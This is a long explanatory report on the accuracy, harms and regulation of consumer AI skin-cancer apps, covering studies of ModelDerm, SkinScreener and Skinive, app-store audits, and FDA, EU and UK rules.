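Even a clear rise in diagnoses would not show whether anyone lived longer. Doctors would have found some of the extra cancers in a one-year study the next year, and finding them earlier may or may not change the outcome. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused symptoms or death. No one can identify an overdiagnosed cancer under the microscope, so a patient with one goes through unnecessary surgery and worry and may well believe that the app saved their life. In the insurance study, about a third of the users' claims in the combined category were for precancers such as actinic keratosis, whose early detection Smak Gregoor and colleagues call "clinically less relevant".

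Long follow-up can help to distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis. If the app only finds cancers sooner, the number of diagnoses in the group without it should catch up over the years, but if the app causes overdiagnosis, a gap will remain. The Dutch trial will have trouble measuring this because the researchers gave the app to both groups in the second phase. The same uncertainty applies to skin examinations by doctors. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, finds too little evidence to weigh the benefits of widespread skin cancer screening against its harms.

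### What people photograph for themselves

Researchers can learn little from insurance claims about how accurate an app is on users' own pictures. They rarely find out what a lesion photographed at home turned out to be, so they have to estimate.

Han, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea*, used such pictures without needing diagnoses. They studied ModelDerm, a free service that suggests three possible conditions for each photograph, and counted a cancer among the three as a warning. They measured sensitivity on pictures from nine Korean university hospitals, which included 4,250 cases of skin cancer. ModelDerm flagged 78.2% of the cancer pictures. They measured specificity from the service's logs of about 1.7 million requests from 228 countries. In Korea, 12.0% of requests produced a warning. They treated all these warnings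 as false alarms, which gives a specificity of 88.0%. Worldwide, specificity was 90.0%.

They call the method conservative because some of the warnings it counts as errors must have been right. Miscounting them makes the specificity look lower than it is, provided that the software flags cancers more often than it flags photographs in general. The underestimate is small when cancer is rare. If one request in 100 showed a cancer and ModelDerm caught 78.2% of the cancers, its true specificity in Korea would be 88.7%, and about one warning in 15 would be correct.

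That caution applies only to the specificity. Han and colleagues describe the 78.2% sensitivity as the best that users could expect, because dermatology trainees or professional photographers took the hospital pictures with good cameras, and the researchers removed blurred ones. In *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, an earlier version of the software had already done worse on images from patients' internet searches. The two percentages together do not give ModelDerm's accuracy at home, because the sensitivity is an upper limit and the specificity is a lower limit. They also come from partly different software, since an older version processed the requests made in 2022 and 2023.

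The 88.0% also covers acne, rashes and infections, many of which are easy to tell from cancer, so it doesn't measure performance on moles alone. The 371,757 users made between four and five requests each on average, and some of these were repeat scans of the same lesion. Han and colleagues think that people often repeat a scan after a cancer warning, which would inflate the count of false alarms.

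The researchers also tested a stricter rule for warnings, counting only ModelDerm's first suggestion. In the logs, this cut the share of Korean requests with a warning from 12.0% to 2.1%, but on the hospital pictures the software recognised only about half of the cancers under the same rule.

The SkinScreener study comes closer to home use because the app's users took all 1,428 photographs with their own phones, but it left out some of their worst pictures. A program drew 1,567 photographs at random from 12,766, and Philipp Efferl, who worked for the app's maker at the time, then removed 139 that broke the study's rules. The rules excluded out-of-focus pictures and lesions that were bleeding, covered by hair, or on or next to the ears, nose or eyes. Kränke and colleagues compared the app's results with the judgments of their panel of dermatologists, not with biopsies.

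Judging by the published figures, the panel of dermatologists wanted a doctor to examine 307 of the 1,428 lesions, or 21%. SkinScreener flagged 236 of these and cleared the other 71. It also flagged 214 lesions that the panel considered harmless. Counting the senior dermatologist's second look would raise the app's sensitivity from 77% to about 83%. But he rechecked only lesions on which the app and the panel had disagreed, so the second look could only improve the app's results. Kränke and colleagues conclude that such apps are "reliable for use by non-professionals". That conclusion is hard to accept, because the app cleared nearly a quarter of the lesions that the panel wanted a doctor to examine.

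### False reassurance

Murad Alam, the Northwestern study's senior author, considers false reassurance worse than a false alarm because someone with a melanoma may lose months before seeing a doctor. Melanoma survival figures support his view of how harmful that error can be. It is harder to establish how often false reassurance delays care, because the app must judge a cancer harmless and the user must then put off a doctor's visit they would otherwise have made.

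There is plenty of evidence that apps miss cancers. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, a 2026 review, cites studies in which apps rated nearly 30% of melanomas low risk, and warns that such results may delay care. SkinScreener cleared 978 of its users' lesions, but the dermatologists wanted 71 of these (7%) examined, or 49 (5%) after the second look. Without biopsies, nobody knows how many of those were cancers.

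There is less evidence that people change their plans. In a pilot study that Wakkee described, researchers asked 50 patients who wanted to see a GP about a lesion whether they would still go if the app rated it low risk. Half said they would not. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with one worrying spot each, 17 received a wrong all-clear. If all 17 had been planning to see a doctor and half of them changed their minds, eight or nine people with a cancer or precancer would put off the visit. But patients may not act as they say they would, and Wakkee's team is now studying what they actually do.

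Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026), in *Effect Of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust*, asked 879 Dutch adults how they would respond to imaginary app results. The odds that people intended to follow the advice were 2.9 times as high after a high-risk result as after a low-risk one. This suggests that people heed warnings more readily than all-clears, which would limit the harm from false reassurance. Participants also trusted advice supervised by a dermatologist more than advice from AI alone, rating their trust at an average of 77 out of 100 compared with 66. A supervised all-clear is therefore more likely to keep someone from seeing a doctor, so the supervision needs to be reliable.

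The insurance records offer a rough check on real behaviour. If low-risk results had kept many people with cancer away from doctors, users who received only those results should have had fewer cancer claims than similar non-users. The rates were about the same (2.8% for users and 2.6% for non-users). This is only mildly reassuring, because people who download the app may have more suspicious spots to begin with, which could hide a real drop in visits. The records also reflect the software and human review together. In 2019, SkinVision's dermatologists checked every photograph and changed 1,277 low-risk ratings to high risk. The app's current instructions mention checks only of flagged photographs.

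The results are more worrying for users who had already had a skin cancer or precancer. Their odds of a cancer claim were about 17% lower than those of matched non-users with the same history. Some may have skipped a check because the app gave them an all-clear. But they also had fewer claims for unrelated skin problems, so they may simply see dermatologists less often.

Well-documented cases of an app delaying a diagnosis are hard to find, and published concerns are mostly about possible harm. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because a patient whose melanoma is found late may not mention using an app, and an insurer's records of the diagnosis would not normally include the app's earlier result.

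### False alarms

Unneeded care is the best-documented harm, because it appears in billing records. In the insurance study, GPs carried out 75 biopsies or excisions per 1,000 app users, compared with 34 per 1,000 non-users. Hospital dermatologists removed about 20 benign lesions per 1,000 users, compared with five. Worried people would have had some of these procedures anyway, but the randomised trial also found more surgery among people offered the app. Care for those offered the app cost an average of €63, compared with €47 for the control group.

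A small excision usually does far less harm than a missed melanoma, so counting the two errors equally would overstate the harm from false alarms. But false alarms are much more common, as the earlier calculation for 1,000 moles suggests, and they take up time that dermatologists could spend on patients with cancer. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that in focus groups with 16 dermatologists and 17 GPs, doctors feared needless visits and patients who would demand a referral because of an app, regardless of the doctor's opinion. One GP was less worried, expecting extra work but also the chance to see possible cancers sooner.

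Human review can remove some false alarms. SkinVision's dermatologists downgraded 34% of the algorithm's high-risk ratings in 2019. But users saw the algorithm's rating immediately and could wait up to 48 hours for the correction. The Dutch figures don't measure users' anxiety during that wait or while waiting for a biopsy result.

Developers can also choose to raise fewer alarms. Han and colleagues say they designed ModelDerm to favour specificity because laypeople may scan often and without a doctor's guidance, and they accept that it will miss more cancers. Alam considers a missed cancer worse than a false alarm, which leads to the opposite choice. His view is easier to justify for someone with one changing mole than for someone who scans 50 unchanged ones every month, yet many apps use the same threshold for both.

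### People who cannot easily see a dermatologist

Defenders of the apps point out that many people have no dermatologist to ask and would otherwise rely on their own judgement, which may be worse. Han and colleagues put a quiz online in which people from 138 countries judged whether lesions in hospital photographs were cancerous. Across 61,066 answers, participants correctly identified 55.2% of the cancers and 84.3% of the harmless conditions. ModelDerm scored 86.8% and 91.0% on the same cases. The quiz used good photographs, and participants could not feel the lesions or remember how they had looked a year earlier. Even so, a competent app could plausibly improve on an untrained person's judgement.

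There are also individual success stories. The Independent's *Woman diagnoses cancerous mole on ankle through smartphone app* describes a woman whose app told her to seek immediate medical attention. A friend who was a nurse gave the same advice after seeing a picture of the mole, and surgeons removed a melanoma within weeks. The app may well have prompted her to act, but nobody can know how long she would have waited without it.

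A bad app may do the most harm to people with the least access to doctors. The researchers behind the 2013 Pittsburgh test worried that uninsured and poorer people would rely on a cheap app instead of seeing a doctor, according to the University of Pittsburgh's medical centre (UPMC, 2013). Doctors in the Dutch focus groups feared that apps would leave out people with dark skin or little experience of technology. SkinVision advises against use on darker skin, and the SkinScreener study excluded the two darkest skin types. ModelDerm is free and available worldwide, yet only 2.9% of its requests came from Africa, compared with 47.9% from Europe.

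An app also can't perform a biopsy. Where the wait for a dermatologist is long, people who get correct warnings join the same queue as people who get false alarms, and the false alarms make it longer. A good app could still help by moving the most suspicious lesions to the front, but only if a clinic acts on its results. The Dutch trial can't settle whether apps help in such places, because its participants had health insurance and a GP to visit. A trial in a place with few dermatologists would be more informative, particularly if it recorded how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis.

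### Advice after the December study

The advice after the Northwestern study was to treat the apps with caution and not rely on them alone. Angela Lamb, the dermatologist ABC News interviewed, thinks people should not use them even to sort worrying spots from harmless ones.

The most important rule for people who use an app anyway is to see a doctor about anything they would have had checked without it, even if the app rates it harmless. If they follow this rule, false reassurance cannot delay their care, but the app can only add visits, some useful and many not. People who want fewer needless appointments will be tempted to break the rule, and the apps tested so far are not accurate enough to make that safe.

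The researchers and Lamb recommend the ABCDE signs of melanoma, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes:

- Asymmetry: one part of the mole or spot looks different from another.
- Border: the edge is jagged.
- Colour: the colour is uneven.
- Diameter: the spot is bigger than a pea.
- Evolving: the spot has changed in recent weeks or months.

The CDC advises people to talk to a doctor if they notice any of these. A user can check the last sign better than most apps can, because a single photograph cannot show change. The list is for melanoma and does not cover the bumps, scaly patches and unhealed sores that can be signs of other skin cancers. Some melanomas with little pigment may not show the colour sign. Lamb tells her patients to contact her quickly about anything that bleeds, burns or itches.

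## What the app stores sell and what regulators require

App stores offer little information to help people choose a better app than the ones in the Northwestern study. Several groups of researchers have audited the stores by reading listings and makers' websites and searching for published studies. These audits measured how much makers disclose and did not test the apps' accuracy.

### Audits of the stores

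The AI task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology (EADV) conducted the most recent large audit. According to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026), the task force searched the Apple and Google stores in January 2024 and found 1,746 possible apps. It also searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for publications about them. Removing unrelated products left 420 apps from 44 European countries, ranging from video consultations to disease guides. In May 2026 the task force searched again, this time only for AI skin-cancer tools.

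In the 2024 search, about 50 of the apps (12%) used AI, and about 21 of those (41%) were for diagnosing skin cancer. The 2026 search added 17, for a total of 38. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps in Mobile AI Dermatology* (2026) describes all 38 as currently available. That would mean the first 21 were all still available after more than two years, which seems unlikely given that six apps disappeared before the Northwestern team could test them. The 38 may be a running total that includes some apps no longer on sale.

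Only 20% of the 420 apps were linked to any publication in PubMed, and most of those publications only mentioned the app in passing. Researchers had studied 24 of the apps in clinical trials, including five in randomised trials, and six in ordinary use after release. The newest products had the least evidence. Only one of the 17 AI skin-cancer tools that the task force added in 2026 was linked to peer-reviewed evidence.

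Only 2% of the 420 apps reported a CE mark, which a maker puts on a product to declare that it meets European safety rules. The figure is low partly because some apps, such as flashcards for medical students, don't need a medical-device mark. But even if all of the marked apps, at most ten, were skin-cancer tools, about half of the 21 such tools in the 2024 search would have reported no mark.

The task force also compared the 38 AI tools with its own recommendations for good practice. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

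| Information the maker had made public | AI skin-cancer tools (of 38) |
|---|---|
| Cost of the download | 35 (92%) |
| Privacy of users' data | 33 (87%) |
| Involvement of dermatologists or other specialists | 16 (42%) |
| Consent for commercial use of data | 14 (37%) |
| Extent of clinical testing | 12 (32%) |
| Range of skin tones in the training pictures | 8 (21%) |
| Whether accuracy holds across patient groups and phones | 5 (13%) |
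| Monitoring after release | 3 (8%) |

Most developers did not reply when the task force asked for more documents, so some may have done tests they never published. A developer could earn the high privacy score by describing its practices, even if those included selling users' photographs to another company. Only 14 developers described asking for consent to such uses.

Audits disagree widely about the size of the market. *Mobile Applications in Dermatology From 2013 to 2025* (Kamel, Ziogaite and colleagues, 2025) counted 474 apps, of which 176 (37%) used AI, three times the share that the EADV found. Much of the difference comes from what each audit looked for. The 2025 paper's search terms included "glowy skin" and "poreless", and the most reviewed app on its list was a photo editor. *Usefulness of Smartphones in Dermatology* (Ouellette and Rao, 2022) had counted 632 apps under different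 rules, so the lower total in 2025 doesn't mean that the market shrank.

The number of apps for checking one's own skin has grown slowly. In 2025, Kamel and colleagues counted 51 apps for self-diagnosis and self-monitoring, compared with about 41 in a similar category in a 2013 audit (17.9% of 229 apps). The total across all categories more than doubled over the same period, mostly because of beauty and skincare products. Kamel and colleagues categorised the apps from their store descriptions without downloading them, so they could not check whether an app that advertised AI used it.

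For an audit published in *JAMA Dermatology* in March 2024, Shannon Wongvibulsin and colleagues searched the app stores in late 2023 and narrowed 909 apps to 41 that used AI for skin conditions. Practical Dermatology's *Analysis of Dermatology Mobile Apps with AI Capability Reveals Weaknesses, Transparency Concerns* (2024) reports that ten of the 41 claimed to diagnose conditions but lacked scientific support. Five of the 41 had a supporting peer-reviewed publication, and only one of those publications was a prospective multicentre trial. None of the makers provided the images they had used to develop their software.

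### How to read a maker's accuracy claim

Skinive, a Dutch company whose app has had more than a million downloads, publishes more than most app makers. Its report on the 2026 version of its software gives a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 93.1% on 27,829 images. That sensitivity covers skin conditions of every kind, including acne and fungal infections. For precancers and cancers, Skinive reports a sensitivity of 91.9%, which means the software missed about 8% of them, about three times the overall miss rate of 2.6%.

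Skinive's headline figure may include cases in which the software identified the wrong kind of disease. In three of the four years the company reports, the overall sensitivity is identical to the specificity for harmless growths, a group that includes healthy skin. The company therefore seems to have counted a diseased lesion as detected whenever the software did not place it in the harmless group, even if it mistook a melanoma for eczema.

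Skinive tested each version on the same pictures, which makes it possible to compare them.

| Skinive's published figures | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all conditions | 93.0% | 98.2% | 95.9% | 97.4% |
| Sensitivity, precancers and cancers | 82.6% | 96.3% | 90.2% | 91.9% |
| Specificity, precancers and cancers | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.3% | 94.8% |

Skinive describes the rise from 82.6% to 91.9% as its greatest progress. But the 2022 version caught 96.3% of precancers and cancers with the same specificity as the 2026 version. On these figures, the newer software misses more than twice as many and raises no fewer false alarms. Skinive changed how it classified several conditions in 2026, including two in the malignant group, which may account for part of the drop since 2022.

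A sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 94.8% would still pass both Northwestern targets comfortably. The comparison favors Skinive, though, because its specificity includes pictures of acne and warts that the software did not flag as cancer, while the Northwestern set contained only biopsied lesions. Even at Skinive's figures, if one in 100 photographed spots were concerning, only about 15% of the app's cancer warnings would be correct.

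Skinive does not give a separate figure for melanoma. If melanomas made up 8% of the precancer and cancer group, the software could miss all of them and still score 91.9%. That is unlikely, but one of the Northwestern apps did miss every melanoma. A reader would also need to know how many diagnoses were confirmed by biopsy and whether the software rejected any pictures as too poor to assess.

Skinive assembled the test set itself in 2021 and says it has not used those pictures for training since. However, a developer who keeps choosing new versions by their scores on the same pictures can gradually fit the software to them without training on them. The company calls the exercise an internal analysis, not an external clinical study, and its founder is one of the three authors. Skinive plans to test the software on outside collections next, and those results would be much stronger evidence.

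### What American law requires

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, lists the software functions it regulates, and one of them is analysing a picture of a skin lesion and giving the user an assessment of its risk. Skin-scanner apps do almost exactly this. According to the FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, the agency takes the same risk-based approach to software as to other devices, so a product isn't exempt just because it is an app.

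Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions that software must meet to qualify, and the first excludes anything intended to analyse a medical image. The exemption also doesn't cover consumer apps, because it is for software that supports health professionals, not patients.

#### Wellness labels and disclaimers

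Some makers describe their products as aids to "wellness" or "skin awareness", and the FDA treats low-risk wellness products leniently. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, replaced guidance from 2019, and an accompanying summary of the same title describes these products as ones that promote a healthy lifestyle. According to an archived FDA page, the agency also chooses not to enforce device rules against certain lower-risk software, including some that may legally be devices. An app that only stores dated photographs of moles might qualify for lenient treatment, but one that rates a mole's cancer risk is much less likely to.

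Besides a product's label, the FDA also considers what the product does and what its maker claims. In July 2025 the agency sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness wearables, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP presented its product as a wellness device, but National Law Review reports that the FDA pointed to the daily blood pressure estimates and WHOOP's description of the results as "medical grade". The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory likewise warns clients in *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* that references to disease, or functions that suggest a clinical decision, can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight.

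Another law firm, Cohen Healthcare Law, concludes that a client's app that checks lesions for cancer is providing "disease care". By the same reasoning, a cancer-risk rating is still disease care even if the maker adds that the app is "not a diagnostic tool". A disclaimer can still help the maker in practice, because an agency with limited staff may pursue bolder claims first.

#### What the FDA has authorised

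No skin-cancer app for consumers had FDA approval in 2023, according to *Position statement of the EADV Artificial Intelligence (AI) Task Force* (Sangers, Kittler and colleagues, 2023). A few months later, the *JAMA Dermatology* audit found that none of the 41 apps it examined had approval, and HealthDay's *AAD* (2024) reports that only two of them told users this. There is no clear sign that the FDA has authorised one since. A buyer in December 2026 should assume that an app is unauthorised unless its maker gives a submission number, which anyone can look up in the FDA's public databases.

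The FDA has created two categories for software that helps doctors assess suspicious lesions. It created the first in January 2024, when it authorised DermaSensor, the handheld device for family doctors, about eleven months after receiving the application. The FDA (2024) limits this category to prescription devices for physicians with no training in diagnosing skin cancer.

The second category is for physicians who do have such training. In a 2026 order, the FDA reclassified two older kinds of melanoma aid: optical devices and instruments that measure how skin conducts electricity. Neither category covers a person at home with a phone. A consumer app can't simply get the same authorisation as DermaSensor, because no clinician has examined the lesion before the app is used or has to examine it afterwards.

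Regulators can authorise a product without proof that it improves anyone's health. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) describes a review of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised across medicine. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had tested only three on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as illness or death. An authorised skin app would have passed a check that current apps have not, but buyers might still not know whether using it led to earlier treatment.

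#### The 2015 advertising cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, can act against a misleading app whether or not it is a medical device. In February 2015 it announced cases against the marketers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, which rated a photographed mole's melanoma risk as low, medium or high. The FTC alleged that the marketers lacked adequate evidence that the apps could assess this risk.

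Health Discovery Corporation, which sold MelApp, agreed to pay $17,963, and the first Mole Detective marketers to settle agreed to pay $3,930. The settlements barred them from claiming that an app could detect or diagnose melanoma unless human clinical tests supported the claim. One commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, dissented, arguing that overly strict demands for evidence could discourage useful health apps whose makers were open about the apps' limits.

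The payments were too small to deter a successful company. One of the apps in the January 2026 test cost $9.99 a week, so about 400 subscribers would bring in $3,930 in a week. The ban on unsupported claims was the more serious penalty, but it applied only to the companies and people in those cases. Sangers and colleagues wrote in 2023 that many unapproved apps were on sale in the United States despite the early promise of more FTC enforcement.

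Makers can also learn to avoid the claims that got MelApp and Mole Detective into trouble. If a maker advertises that its app detects melanoma, the FTC has a specific claim to challenge. Acina's "preliminary visual assessment" is a much weaker claim, although a worried user may rely on it just as much.

### What European and British law requires

Under Europe's older rules, skin apps were in class 1, the lowest-risk category of medical device. Makers could generally declare for themselves that a class 1 product complied, so they could sell the apps with very little outside checking. Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* notes that the same class covered plasters and reading glasses. Google's DermAssist, an app for identifying skin conditions, received a class 1 mark, according to *Advances in melanoma*.

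The CE mark was little guide to accuracy. SkinScan, one of the two CE-marked apps in Freeman and colleagues' 2020 review, had a single published test, on 15 moles, and it missed all five melanomas among them. With so few melanomas, its true sensitivity could have been as high as 52%, which would still be poor. Jon Deeks, one of the review's senior researchers, told Physics World that Europe's assessment process was "not fit for protecting the public" from the risks of such apps.

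The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, moved most diagnostic software out of class I. Sangers and colleagues put skin-cancer apps in class IIa, which means that a notified body, a government-approved inspection organisation, must check them before sale. Class IIa is the default for diagnostic software, but the regulation requires class III if the decisions the software informs could cause death or irreversible harm. Some skin-cancer apps may belong in class III, because telling someone that a melanoma is harmless could lead to such harm, although a maker might reply that its app only advises people when to see a doctor.

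The change has been slow to reach products already on sale. An app with a valid class 1 declaration from before May 2021 can legally stay on sale under the weaker class 1 rules until the end of 2028, when it must move to the higher class, provided that its maker applied to a notified body by May 2024 and does not significantly change the app.

Notified bodies do not hold apps to a common standard. Sangers and colleagues object that a developer can meet an accuracy target on a dataset it chose, and that nobody has set a minimum sensitivity or specificity for consumer apps. They want developers to test the apps prospectively on the people who will use them. As of 2023, they knew of no diagnostic skin app that authorities had banned from the European market for lack of proper certification.

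The EU's AI Act classes AI in medical devices that need a notified body's approval as high-risk. It will also require the makers of these devices to manage risks, control the quality of training data and make human oversight possible. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028. On either timetable, skin-scanner apps did not yet have to comply in December 2026. The duties could eventually lead to better information about training pictures, but they don't set a minimum accuracy for detecting melanoma.

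Britain left the EU before the new regulation took effect and kept device rules based on the older directives. Some software can therefore still be sold there as class 1, although Britain also continues to accept many products with European CE marks. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has set out plans to move more software into higher classes. For now, a British buyer needs to know an app's class, because a class 1 mark may be based only on the maker's own declaration that the app meets the rules.

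### Alam's proposals

Murad Alam, the Northwestern study's senior author, has proposed that regulators tell consumers which apps perform well. He also wants developers to disclose in a standard form how they built their apps, and he would require disclaimers advising users to see a dermatologist.

#### A public list of good apps

A list would spare people from interpreting claims like Skinive's. Alam thinks developers lack a commercial reason to improve, and a list could give them one, since a good rating would attract customers. If one agency tested every app on the same secret set of pictures, developers could not choose an easy test for themselves.

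Keeping the list current would be difficult, because apps change and some disappear for good. A table in *Artificial Intelligence in Cutaneous Oncology*, a 2020 review, marks several skin apps as "removed", including one with a published sensitivity of 90%. A rating would have to apply to a particular version and expire when the maker replaced the neural network. Makers could then face a new test with each update, which might discourage improvements.

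The tests would also have to be much larger than Northwestern's. To measure a sensitivity of around 90% to within three percentage points either way, a tester needs roughly 380 concerning lesions, compared with 83 in that study. Measuring sensitivity to melanoma alone with the same precision would take about 380 melanomas, 19 times as many as the Northwestern team had. Checking each skin type separately would take more. Large hospitals could pool enough pictures, but somebody would have to pay to collect them and keep them out of developers' training data.

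If a skin-scanner app lacks the authorisation it legally needs, the FDA could hardly recommend it for performing less badly than the others. It would make more sense for the agency to list authorised apps and warn people about the rest, though for now that list would probably be empty. An independent body could rank unauthorised apps more freely, but a high ranking might encourage people to trust an all-clear from an app that still misses one melanoma in ten.

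#### Standard disclosure

Disclosure would cost makers less than new trials. Sangers and colleagues have already recommended much of what makers should disclose: the app's sensitivity and specificity, the population they tested it on, any groups or devices they did not test, and how the app affects users' decisions and health. Most of the 38 AI tools in the EADV audit would fall short of a rule requiring these items, because only 12 disclosed any clinical testing.

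Skinive's report shows that a long disclosure can still mislead. A standard form would need fixed definitions, a separate sensitivity figure for melanoma and a count of rejected photographs. It should also state whether the maker or someone independent ran the test. Few users would read it, but doctors, journalists and rival companies would, and they could challenge bad claims.

Developers may object that their training data is a trade secret. That is a reasonable argument against publishing every picture, especially since the pictures show patients' bodies, but a much weaker one against publishing test results. A small developer with a good app who can't afford testing has a better objection, because a blank form would make the app look worse than a rival's weak but well-documented one. Public funding for a shared test collection would help.

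#### Required disclaimers

Disclaimers would be the easiest of Alam's proposals to put into practice and would probably achieve the least. Sangers and colleagues write that most apps already tell users not to treat a result as a substitute for medical advice, but that people will probably do so anyway. This is expert judgement rather than an experimental result, but the patients' answers in the Dutch pilot study suggest the same.

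Users will also learn to ignore advice to see a dermatologist if it follows every scan, and many can't see one quickly. A disclaimer would be more useful if it appeared with each low-risk result and gave the app's own error rate, such as "this app misses about 1 in 10 skin cancers". To give that rate, the maker would need test results, which most makers have yet to publish.

A statement of regulatory status would cost little to add and be easy to check, but only two of the 41 apps in the 2024 audit included a notice that they lacked approval. Regulators should not let disclaimers replace enforcement, though, because an app that gives confident verdicts on moles is dangerous even with a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen.

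### What Apple and Google could do

Regulators would struggle to pursue hundreds of small developers in different countries, but two stores distribute nearly all the apps. Sangers and colleagues want the stores to admit only AI apps with the correct CE mark, and regulators to search the stores for uncertified apps, starting with the most downloaded. That order makes sense because removing one popular bad app would protect more people than removing twenty rarely used ones.

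In its review guidelines, Apple tells developers to disclose the data and methods behind accuracy claims for health measurements, and to remind users to check with a doctor before making medical decisions. Google requires developers to declare their apps' health features. Judging by the audits, developers still publish little evidence under these rules. A risk rating from a photograph may not count as a "measurement" under Apple's guidelines, or reviewers may not ask for proof. Apple and Google also take a commission on many subscriptions, so they lose money when they remove a popular paid app.

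Stores could easily check for a certificate, because they would not have to judge accuracy themselves. The check's value would depend on how well the certificate reflects accuracy. SkinScan had a certificate, and so did the app that cleared several rare cancers in the 2021 test on stored pictures. The check would keep out makers who ignored the law entirely, but it would not remove certified apps with poor accuracy, which might look more trustworthy than before.

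The proposal would also benefit companies that already have certificates. Tobias Sangers, lead author of the position statement and the 2026 audit, has worked on research that SkinVision funded, and several other task force members have ties to companies that make skin-imaging products. They declare these interests, and the case for removing illegal apps doesn't depend on who makes it. Still, these interests are a reason to have someone outside the industry set the accuracy standard.

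Strict rules could also remove products that help people. Sangers and colleagues think good apps could improve access to care in rural areas with few dermatologists. A free service may be unable to afford a large trial, and its users would lose it even if it was better than their own guesses. Ohlhausen raised this concern in 2015. It applies more to an app with promising independent results than to one whose maker has published none, which is the case for most apps so far.

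Removing scanner apps from the stores also wouldn't stop people from asking software about their moles. They can use a website or upload a photograph to a general chatbot, which its maker may not intend or advertise as a medical device. In the January 2026 test, free ChatGPT did better than three paid scanner apps, so some users would be no worse off switching to it. But a rule that covers only apps with "skin" or "mole" in their names would leave people able to get the same false reassurance from websites and chatbots.

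Regulators could limit the damage to useful products by demanding the most evidence for the most dangerous output, the all-clear that tells a user a mole is harmless. An app that stores photographs and helps users notice changes could face light rules if it doesn't judge the lesion. Before an app could give the all-clear, its maker would have to show how often it called melanomas harmless in photographs taken by users. Some makers would respond by telling everyone to see a doctor, and customers would soon notice that they were paying for the same advice every time.
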